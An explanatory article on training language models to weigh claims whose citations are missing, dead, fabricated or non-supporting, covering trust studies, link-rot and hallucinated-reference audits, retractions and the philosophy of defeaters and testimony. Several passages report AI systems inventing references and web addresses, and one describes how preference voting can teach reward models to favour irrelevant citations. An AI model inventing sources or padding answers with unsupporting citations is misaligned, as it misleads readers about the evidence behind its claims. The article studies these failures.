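# Training language models to handle claims whose citations are missing or broken

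## What a citation does, and where a language model meets one

A citation links a statement to a document so that readers can see where the statement came from. Scholars, journalists, lawyers and Wikipedia editors all use citations, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models learn to predict what comes next in a passage from enormous quantities of text, much of which contains citations. Some of these citations don't work because someone removed the reference list, the web page is gone, the cited article doesn't exist, or the article is about something else.

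When a citation has failed in one of these ways, a model has to decide how far to believe the statement it accompanies. Accepting every statement with a bracketed number after it is a poor policy, and so is rejecting every statement whose link fails, since plenty of true statements have dead links. Training a model to do better begins with breaking the citation into its parts.

### Claim, source and support

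A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, considered separately from anything its author cites for it. A *source* is the document a citation points to. A *citation marker* is the text, such as [7] or (Smith 2014), that directs the reader to an entry in a reference list or to a web address. A source *supports* a claim if someone who read the source would agree that it states or implies the claim.

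Take an invented sentence about invented wells:

> 31% of 420 sampled wells exceeded the arsenic limit [7].

The claim is everything in the sentence except the [7]. Whether it is true depends on the water in the wells, while whether the citation supports it depends on the text of the cited document. If the laboratory's instrument read too high, a report that lists 130 contaminated wells out of 420 still supports the claim, because 130 out of 420 is 31%, but the claim is false. If the figure is right but the author typed the wrong number in the brackets, the claim is true but the citation doesn't support it. A model that concludes a claim is false because the cited source doesn't support it has confused support with truth.

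The same sentence can stand on four different footings:

- The citation supports the claim. [7] leads to a survey report, the report opens, and a table in it lists 130 of 420 wells above the limit.
- The citation is a dead link. [7] leads to a page on a county website, the county has since rebuilt the site, and the address returns an error.
- The citation is fabricated. [7] gives authors, a journal and a year for an article that nobody ever wrote.
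- The citation is non-supporting. [7] opens without trouble and turns out to be a survey of nitrate in the same wells, with no arsenic figures in it.

A reader can't tell these cases apart from the sentence alone and has to follow the citation marker. Even then, a dead link and a fabricated citation can look alike at first, because a search is likely to fail for both a fabricated article and a real but obscure one. The four cases also differ in how common they are, which matters to anyone who has to guess.

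### Checking and signalling

A citation lets a reader check a claim and signals that someone had evidence for it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory for each function. The first is the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to monitor them less, which makes a citation a tool for monitoring. The second is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's "social proof", people's habit of treating what others do or endorse as a guide. On that view, a citation works as an endorsement even if nobody opens it.

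Ordinary chatbot users describe both functions of a citation. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight of them in the United States. One liked sources as proof of what the chatbot had written. Another said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", but had also followed chatbot links to websites that did not exist.

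The jobs can fail separately. Nobody can check the arsenic figure at the dead link any more, but the signal mostly survives, because whoever wrote the sentence probably had a county page open at the time. The fabricated article leaves nothing to check, and there was never any evidence behind the marker. Readers can still check the nitrate survey, and doing so shows them that the signal was misleading.

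A citation is also stronger evidence that someone checked the source when inventing one would be difficult or risky. A researcher who invents a reference in a journal article risks their career. A language model can produce a plausible author, title and year without having read anything, so its citations are weaker evidence that anyone checked.

### What citations do to readers who rarely check

Ding and colleagues tested the signal in a live experiment in March 2024. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in research, and asked each to type ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut any that ran past three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citation, one citation or five, according to a random assignment. (The published group sizes, 108, 96 and 101, add up to 305, a small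 discrepancy.)

For the groups with citations, the website ran the finished answer through a Google search and attached the top result, or the top five, as bracketed numbers. Hovering the mouse over a number brought up the web address. For 87 of the 197 people in these groups, the website swapped in addresses from the searches for earlier participants' questions, so that the citations had no particular connection to the answer. After each answer the participant rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* gives the averages, with the random and relevant citations pooled:

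| Citations shown | Mean trust (1–10) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Both gains over no citation are statistically significant but modest, between a sixth and a fifth of a standard deviation. Five citations did no better than one.

A regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other traits separated the effects of relevant and random citations. Having a citation raised trust by 0.394 points, but if the citation was random, the increase was 0.268 points smaller. A random citation therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points, roughly a third of the increase from a relevant one. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. The estimate points that way, but it is small given that each of the two coefficients has a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treated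 some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten of them, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is stronger.

The "relevant" citations were only pages on the right topic, which the experiment compared with pages on the wrong one. The search engine found the relevant pages after ChatGPT had written the answer, and the experiment did not test whether they supported it. The nitrate survey in the wells example could easily have counted as a relevant citation.

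Participants rarely checked citations, hovering over one in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Of the 197 people, 83 did so at least once. People shown five citations were more likely to check at least once than people shown one (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96). Answers whose citations people checked got lower trust ratings. When someone had checked a random citation, mean trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation, so checking seems to have removed the trust that a random citation had added.

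Participants chose when to check citations, so the experiment cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they already doubted the answer. The monitoring theory predicts the second order, though Ding and colleagues come close to claiming the first in their abstract. People who hovered over a random citation, and so saw an address from someone else's question, did not trust the chatbot less on the questions that followed. This is some evidence against the idea that checking did much to lower trust, but hovering shows only an address, and nobody in the study had to read a source.

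Warren and colleagues found a weaker effect in a larger experiment. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question on plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. In half the conditions, the answer was wrong, such as a starting dose five times too high. Trust in answers with source icons underneath was about 0.16 standard deviations higher than trust in answers with a percentage for the chatbot's confidence, but did not differ significantly from trust in answers with no indicator. Icons on a screenshot are a weaker stimulus than live links under an answer to one's own question, which may explain the difference between the two studies. Citations probably increase trust slightly.

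People in Warren and colleagues' study could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones by the answer alone. Before they learned which answers were correct, they trusted correct ones more than wrong ones by only 0.08 standard deviations. Afterwards the difference was 1.9, and the type of indicator no longer mattered. Checking sources should help. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and others in which people who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the answer, though they still relied on it too often. But it is hard to get people to check. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser and found that citations made them trust the answers more, without feeling a need to check the sources.

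### How a model learns, and where it meets citations

These habits of human readers matter for models because human judgements go into their training.

Training starts with *pretraining*. Developers collect large amounts of text from web crawls, books and articles. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions of the next word or piece of a word. Most of a model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage.

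The next stage of training is *fine-tuning*. Developers give the model examples of a task together with the responses they want, and adjust its parameters to make such responses more likely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual number of examples as thousands to millions.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be an automatic test, such as a check that a program runs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's rankings of responses so that it can score millions of responses in those people's place.

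In *retrieval*, a search tool fetches documents while the model is answering a question, and the system adds their text to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. This does not change the model's parameters. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe retrieval as a remedy for the model's fixed training data, which is out of date for recent events and sparse on niche subjects.

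Citations appear in a model's training text, its prompt and its own output, and what the model can do about them differs in each.

Training text comes largely from the open web. Anthropic (2026), in its public summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5, lists web crawling from March 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI's equivalent document for GPT-5.5 describes filtering its public web datasets for quality and removing duplicates before training. During pretraining, the model cannot follow a citation to its source. All four versions of the wells sentence reach it as the same string of characters, ending in [7], and the prediction task rewards it equally for learning any of them. The survey report itself may be somewhere in the training data too, but nothing links it to the sentence that cites it. Often the reference list is also missing, which leaves a *dangling marker*, a [7] with no matching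 entry.

When the sentence appears in the prompt, it might come from a report the user pasted in or a page a search tool fetched. If the model has a browsing tool, it can open [7] and read the table of wells. Otherwise it has only the sentence, the marker, perhaps a reference entry, and whatever it learned in training about arsenic in groundwater.

In its own output, the model writes the citation marker itself. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models, when instructed to cite what they consulted, gave at least one web address in between 84.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 98.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of answers. Researchers use *attribution* for linking each statement in a model's output to a source that supports it. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) separates systems that draw on outside documents from those that rely on knowledge in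 the model's parameters. Among the studies with outside documents, 73 use systems that retrieve sources before writing, 22 use systems that write first and then look for sources, and five use systems that attach sources while writing. Ding and colleagues' website wrote first and searched afterwards. A citation found after writing may well support the statement, but it doesn't show where the statement came from.

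If the people who compare responses reward citations they have not read, a reward model will learn to do the same, and the language model will learn to supply them. Miroyan and colleagues found signs of this in about 12,000 votes by members of the public, who chose between pairs of answers from models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For some 800 conversations, an automated pipeline compared each claim with the page it cited. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.285), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). Each coefficient corresponds to odds of winning about a third higher for one step up in the study's normalised scale. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But if voters were responding to the citations themselves, a reward model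 fitted to such votes would reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones.

Expert judges seem stricter about citations than the public. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second dataset, of only 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators marked answers down when the numbers in the text did not match the reference list. The annotators in both datasets may have been stricter because they had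 access to the cited sources, because of their training, or because of the kind of question; the studies do not settle which. Whatever the reason, a developer's choice of judges affects what the model learns a citation is for.

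## Telling citation failures apart, and how common each is

The wells sentence had one sound citation and three bad ones, but citations can fail in other ways too. A reader may find a claim with no source to follow, a link that won't load, a reference that no catalogue lists, or a document that opens but doesn't help. Each of these problems has several possible causes, some much more common than others, and the reader can rarely see which one is responsible.

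### Nothing to follow

If the arsenic sentence has no [7], it has *no citation*, and the reader can't tell whether its author had a source. A dangling marker suggests that a reference once existed, although a bracketed number can also be a footnote or an equation number. The two cases look identical if someone cleans the text by deleting both the bracketed numbers and the reference list. To tell them apart, a reader then needs another copy that still has its references, such as the publisher's version.

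How common both failures are depends heavily on the kind of text. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, sampled 50,000 English Wikipedia articles for the Pew Research Center and found that 82% had at least one reference link to an outside page. The other 18% had none, though some may cite printed books. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers processed for training language models, and found a reference section in only three, so almost any numbered marker left in that text is dangling.

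### A link that won't load

When a browser requests a web page, the server returns a three-digit status code. The best known, 404, means that the server has nothing at that address. It is the usual response both for a deleted page and for an address that a language model made up. A 403 means that the server has denied access, often because it classified the visitor as a bot. Other codes and timeouts may only mean that the site is temporarily down. A failed link can therefore mean that the page is gone, the citation was fabricated, the source is paywalled, the site has a temporary fault, or the address of an existing page was mistyped.

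Some bad links produce no error. In a "soft 404", the server reports success but the page contains only a message that the article isn't there. Some sites redirect every unknown address to their home page, so an invented link can appear to work.

Dead links are common. In October 2023, Chapekis and colleagues tried to open almost a million pages that the web archive Common Crawl had saved between 2013 and 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Dead links were less common among those that somebody had chosen to include, at 11% of Wikipedia's reference links, 6% of links on government pages and 5% of links on news pages. These figures are probably low, because the researchers counted soft 404s and most timeouts as live pages. Samples that reach further back have a higher share of dead links. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024)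 followed 27.3 million addresses archived from 1996 to 2021 and found only 35% still active in 2023.

When a language model supplies a broken link, the page may have disappeared, but the model may well have invented the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tried to distinguish these cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, an audit published in April 2026. They requested each address and set aside the 403s. For all other failed requests, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed broken links with a saved copy as "stale" and those without one as "hallucinated". They also turned the check into a tool that models can use to repair their own links.

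The audit covered ten systems answering 100 research queries in Chinese and English. Some of these systems ran a web search before answering. Others were "deep research" agents, which search many times and write a long report. The results for six of them show how much the mix of failures varies:

| System | All broken links | No saved copy | Saved copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
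| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These are older models, and the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rows rest on fewer than 400 links each.

Rao and colleagues' figures are a reasonable lower bound for the share of links that are broken, since they left out doubtful cases. They also describe their rates of invented links as conservative lower bounds, but those rates could be too high, because they count a real page that nobody archived as invented, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) suggests that the error could be large. It reports a search of the Wayback Machine for Pew's general sample of web pages, all of which had once existed. By then 27% of the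 sample was dead, and the archive had copies of only about half of those dead pages (13% of the sample).

If the archive had also missed half of the real pages behind the models' broken links, the 4.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's links that were broken but had a saved copy would imply about as many real pages without one. That is more than enough to account for all of the 3.0% that were broken and had no saved copy. The same is true of OpenAI's deep research agent, but about 8% of all links from Gemini's agent would still be invented. Link rot is an unlikely explanation for the two GPT models' broken links, because none of those had a saved copy. Half is probably too high an estimate, because pages that a search engine returns are likely to be better archived than a random sample. When the Internet Archive followed 88,000 outside links from *New York Times* pages of 2013, 40% were dead, and it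 had copies of nearly all of the dead ones. But it took those *Times* pages from its own collection, so the sample favours well-archived links.

A missing copy is also becoming weaker evidence, especially for news. Lozo (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that 241 sites block the Internet Archive's crawler, including 23 news organisations that want to keep their articles out of AI training. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports a later count of more than 340 American local news sites that limit its access. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), the *Guardian* still lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the interface that programs use to look up copies. An automated check would find no copy of a *Guardian* article even if the archive had one.

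A 403 means the server refused the request, whereas a 404 means it found no page. In a second part of the audit, which covered 168,021 links from three models, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links returned a 403, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues reopened 383 of these in a real browser. About 16% showed the page, 84% showed a paywall or a bot check on a working site, and only one or so was dead. A 403 is therefore weak evidence about whether a source exists. A publisher that blocks bots may return one for any address, including an invented one. A record in the publisher's catalogue would show that the article exists, but someone would still need access to it to check whether it supports the claim.

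The second part also compared 32 fields, using questions written by experts. About 8.2% of links were broken overall, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the range was wider, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures combine dead and invented links, so they don't show in which fields models invent the most links.

AI tools can also invent a link for a real source. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly,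 with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often made up an address even after identifying the right article. DeepSeek named the wrong source 115 times out of 200. The tools have changed considerably since then, and asking for the origin of an excerpt is an unusual request. But every excerpt came from a real article, so a reader would have been wrong to take any of the error pages as a sign that the article didn't exist.

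### A reference that no catalogue lists

A reference without a link has to be searched for in a catalogue by title, author and year. If nothing matches, the citation may be fabricated. It may also be *garbled*, meaning the work exists but somebody got its title, authors or year wrong. Or the work may be real but not listed in the catalogue, as happens with government reports, small journals and publications in languages other than English.

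Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, had to deal with this problem 111 million times. Their May 2026 audit covers the references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked only at whether a work with the cited title exists, in four steps:

1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and allowed for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of references.
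2. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard entries that were probably not academic references. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear match there or if several papers cited it.

Even then, Zhao and colleagues did not call any single leftover reference fabricated. Some references failed to match long before chatbots existed, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. The team treated that share as the normal rate of errors and gaps in the catalogues, and counted only the excess above it as "hallucinated". By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to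 December, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections in 2025.

They call this conservative, mainly because the method misses an invented reference that happens to have a real title. The fourth step also misses some invented references, because it counts a fictitious title as real once several papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. However, anything other than language models that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the excess. Language models are still the most likely main cause, since the excess was larger in papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI-assisted writing.

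A separate audit of PubMed Central found far fewer cases. In a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), the nursing and data science researcher Maxim Topaz describes checking 125 million references in nearly 2.5 million papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. His team found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. At about 50 references per paper, the later figure is one reference in 9,000, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is one in 370. The methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications and had human reviewers check the results to avoid false alarms, so it presumably missed many, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without identifying individual cases. Both audits show a steep rise. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that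 the share of articles with such citations in the Netherlands has also risen, growing sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived.

Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which a small proportion of the references had no match, so one bad reference is limited evidence about the others in the same list.

References that language models write from memory are wrong much more often than those in published papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models without web search, covering structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. In the March 2026 audit, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But many of these "hallucinated" citations are garbled references to real papers.

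Naser searched three catalogues and scored each citation from 0 to 100 against the closest record, with 60% of the score for the title and 20% each for authors and year. The headline figures count any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. Citations scoring from 65 to 79 make up 58.3% of that group, and a model with web search checked 75 of them and classified 71 as real. With the cut-off at 65, hallucination rates for individual models range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate across all ten models drops from 42% to 17%. Citations scoring below 30, which resembled nothing in the catalogues, made up 2.5% of the total. The rest somewhat resembled a real title, and whether to call a heavily distorted title garbled or fabricated depends partly on definition.

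But the audit's headline rates evidently understate how often models fail when recalling citations from memory alone. At the strict cut-off, the rate was 55.0% when Naser asked for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for "recent" ones. Both are above the overall 42%, probably because the total includes prompts in which models chose from a list of real papers. The audit left out the largest models of its time, which may have done better. The 3,030 control responses contained no fabricated citations, but the control prompts explicitly told the models not to cite anything, so this is weak evidence for Naser's conclusion that models fabricate citations only when asked to cite.

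Naser also trained a classifier to spot hallucinated citations from the reference string alone. It uses 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the year. Given one verified and one hallucinated citation, it picks out the hallucinated one about 88% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. On citations from models left out of its training data, it averaged 83%, ranging from 67% for Kimi K2.5 to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Hallucinated citations tended to have shorter author lists, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones.

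The classifier learned from labels set at the strict cut-off, so much of what it detects must be garbling. There is also some circularity, because a reference with missing or wrong authors gets a lower matching score and is therefore more likely to be labelled "hallucinated". The classifier could help decide which references to look up first, but it can't show that a work doesn't exist. Repetition across models is more informative. Titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more.

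A fabricated reference can take the place of a real one. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. Its authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to format references from a list of PubMed IDs, the catalogue numbers of biomedical papers, and had not checked the result. By that account, they had particular papers in mind and Copilot replaced them with invented ones. A reader who sees only the printed list cannot tell this from a case in which there was never any source.

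### A document that opens

When a source opens but doesn't contain the arsenic figure, the citation may be non-supporting, like the nitrate survey, or the *content may have changed* since the author cited it. For example, the county might have replaced its 2019 results with 2024 results at the same address. An archived copy from around the date of the citation can distinguish the two cases. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a study of scholarly articles in which more than 75% of references to web pages led to content that had changed. In a study of doctoral theses, the figure was about 50%. The share of citations that lost their support this way must be smaller, because not every change removes the relevant passage.

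Non-supporting citations are the hardest to count, because someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim. They don't seem to be rare, at least in AI output. Rao and colleagues mention an earlier audit of four AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

A *retracted source* usually opens as well, and its text may fully support the claim. The journal has withdrawn the paper, and the publisher's page normally carries a notice, but a copy saved elsewhere may not. Gracia estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The reliable way to check is to search a database such as Retraction Watch, which listed 62,735 retracted papers when Mohasel Arjomandi used it in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). A retraction doesn't always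 mean the findings are wrong, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or for being published twice.

Scientists go on citing retracted papers, though less often than before retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi compared retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years after it. About 0.48% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cite at least one paper retracted in an earlier year. The problem seems larger when measured as a share of retracted papers. Gracia found that 53% of a random sample of them had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction.

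When judging an author who cites a retracted paper, the date of the citation matters. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) distinguishes editors who cited a paper before its retraction, those who cited it afterwards without mentioning the retraction, and those who mentioned it. Such mentions are unusual in the scientific literature. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a 2021 study in which 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction.

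The frequencies in the table have different denominators, so they can't be added up or ranked against one another.

| Failure | What a reader observes | Check that tells it apart | Measured frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | No marker and no link | Find another copy of the text | Chapekis and colleagues: 18% of English Wikipedia articles had no outside reference link |
| Dangling marker | A [7] with no reference list | Find a copy with its references | Gracia: 2,998 of 3,001 papers in one training collection lacked a reference section |
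| Dead link | An error, often 404 | Look for an archived copy | Chapekis and colleagues: 11% of Wikipedia reference links; 25% of pages from 2013–2023 |
| Changed content | The page opens but the passage is missing | Compare an archived copy from the date of citation | *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*: over 75% of web references in scholarly articles; about 50% in theses |
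| Garbled reference | No exact match, but a similar work exists | Search separately by title words, author and year | Naser: about 24% of citations by ten models were near matches, most of them probably real |
| Paywalled source | A 403, a login page or only an abstract | Open it in an ordinary browser and check the publisher's catalogue | Rao and colleagues: 6.6–17.0% of models' links returned a 403, usually from a paywall or bot check |
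| Retracted source | The paper opens, with or without a notice | Search a retraction database | Mohasel Arjomandi: 0.48% of biomedical papers cite work after its retraction |
| Fabricated citation | An error page, or no match in any catalogue | Search several catalogues and archives, and the contents page of the named journal issue | Zhao and colleagues: 0.21–1.91% of references in four collections; Rao and colleagues: 3.0–13.3% of models' links, including some real pages that nobody archived |
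| Non-supporting citation | The source opens but doesn't state the claim | Read it against the claim, and rule out changed content | Rao and colleagues cite an audit in which 51.5% of AI search engines' sentences had full support |

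## How much a failed citation should change confidence in the claim

A reader who finds that [7] is a dead link, a made-up source or a survey of nitrate still has to decide how likely it is that 31% of the wells exceeded the arsenic limit. Philosophers have long argued about what people should do with a belief after losing the reason for it. Their distinctions help show which failures should lower a reader's confidence, and probability theory provides a way to estimate by how much.

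### Losing a reason for a claim, or gaining one against it

A *defeater* is something that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think the belief is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think the grounds for the belief don't show whether it is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* has an example of evidence against a belief and an example of evidence that only removes the reason for holding it. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there, which gives her a reason to believe that there is no sheep. In the other, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The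 visitor no longer has a reason to think the widgets are red, but has no reason to think they aren't, since red widgets would look the same under the lamps.

If [7] opens and lists only 55 of 420 wells as contaminated, it rebuts the claim. The nitrate survey doesn't rebut it, because it contains nothing about arsenic. Most citation failures remove a reason for believing the claim but leave open whether it is true.

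Strictly, undercutting covers only some of these failures. A citation gives the reader a short argument: a survey found 31%, so the true figure is probably 31%. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the premise to the conclusion, as when the reader learns that the laboratory's instrument read too high. If the citation is fabricated or doesn't support the claim, the premise itself is false, because the cited survey did not find 31%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this separately, as a "reason-defeating" defeater. In its example, Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because an expert called Peter diagnosed one, then learns that the diagnosis came from John, who knows little about computers. Both kinds of defeater remove a reason to believe the claim without giving a reason to disbelieve it, so "undercutting" will cover both here.

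A dead link is more like forgetting the ground for a belief than having that ground defeated. McGrath draws this contrast in *Undercutting Defeat*. In defeat, a person still has the original ground, but it no longer justifies the belief. Someone who forgets loses the ground itself. Similarly, a page behind a dead link may have been excellent evidence, and nothing has discredited it, but nobody can consult it any more.

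### Forgotten evidence and discredited evidence

Gilbert Harman discussed both problems in his 1986 book *Change in View*. In his example, Karen takes an aptitude test and hears that she has a talent for science and music but little for history. Days later, she learns that the results belonged to someone else. By then she has drawn further conclusions from them, and she may not remember which of her beliefs depend on the test.

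Harman compared two rules for such cases. Under the first, people should drop any belief they can't adequately justify. Under the second, they should drop a belief when they positively believe their reasons for it are no good. Harman preferred the second because the first would require people to keep track of their evidence for everything. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) takes up his argument that such record-keeping would wastefully clutter the mind, and adds that people keep most of their beliefs after forgetting what they were originally based on.

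Harman's preferred rule treats dead links and fabricated citations differently. A reader who follows a dead link can't produce the evidence but has no reason to think it was bad, while one who discovers that nobody ever wrote the cited article positively believes that the stated reason is no good.

Alvin Goldman used forgotten evidence to attack *internalism*, the view that only a person's mental states determine whether a belief is justified. In his example, Sally reads in a newspaper's science section that broccoli is good for her. She later forgets where she read it but keeps the belief. Her belief still seems justified, although she no longer has the evidence that justified it.

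Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend internalism by pointing to evidence that Sally still has. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, they argue that people in her position have reason to think that their memories are fairly accurate and that they usually form beliefs for good reasons. Goldman answers that this would also justify someone who got the same belief from a disreputable source and forgot the source. Conee and Feldman respond, according to the Harvard lecture notes *Defending Internalism* (2025), that both people are justified but only the one with the good source has knowledge.

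A language model that learned a claim in pretraining is in much the same position as Sally. It may have no record of the source, and it never saw whether the citation was sound. Developers can't train a model to respond to a difference it can't detect, even though Goldman is right that it matters where a belief came from. The target therefore has to resemble Conee and Feldman's view, in which confidence depends on what the model has read, remembers or can look up. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, sets a similar standard for people who use AI. A reader judges well in trusting a claim if nothing they know gives them reason to doubt it, even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

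People sometimes forget evidence against their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees boxes in the basement, hears that the children have since removed them, then forgets hearing it and still believes the boxes are there. Feldman and McGrath hold that forgotten counterevidence no longer counts against a belief, while Goldman and others find that unacceptable. A copy of a retracted paper without its retraction notice presents a similar problem. A model that sees only the copy has no reason to doubt it, but could find one if it were able to search a retraction database.

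### Whether to trust a statement by default

Unlike Sally, who once read her source, someone who meets a dead link depends on another person having read it. Philosophers call what people learn from one another *testimony*, and few of them doubt its importance. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs a reason to trust the speaker.

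The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces reductionism back to Hume. Reductionists hold that listeners need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Some think it is enough to know that people usually tell the truth. Others, including Elizabeth Fricker, require reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and, more recently, C. A. J. Coady held instead that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, in which the speaker must in fact be reliable and the listener needs some positive reason, though a weaker one than reductionists demand.

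These views have different consequences for a claim with a dead link:

- For Reid and Coady, the reader may go on believing the claim. Links die for many ordinary reasons, so a dead one is no sign that the claim is false.
- For Fricker, the reader needs some other reason to trust the author, such as a good record on groundwater. A county's annual report would probably pass, and an anonymous post would not.
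- For Lackey, knowing that a document is an official report may be reason enough, provided that its author really is reliable, which the reader can't observe.

Critics of default trust argue that it makes people gullible, because it would permit them to believe an anonymous blogger they know nothing about. Lackey gives the example of a notebook, apparently written in English, that passing aliens drop. A reader has no particular reason to doubt its contents, but believing them would still be irrational.

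Critics of reductionism reply that its demands are too hard to meet. To confirm that Alice tells the truth, a listener may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly about Bill. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in following them without knowing anything about the stranger. Some philosophers also cite evidence that people are bad at telling when testimony is false. Warren and colleagues' experiment seems to support this, since the chatbot users in it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

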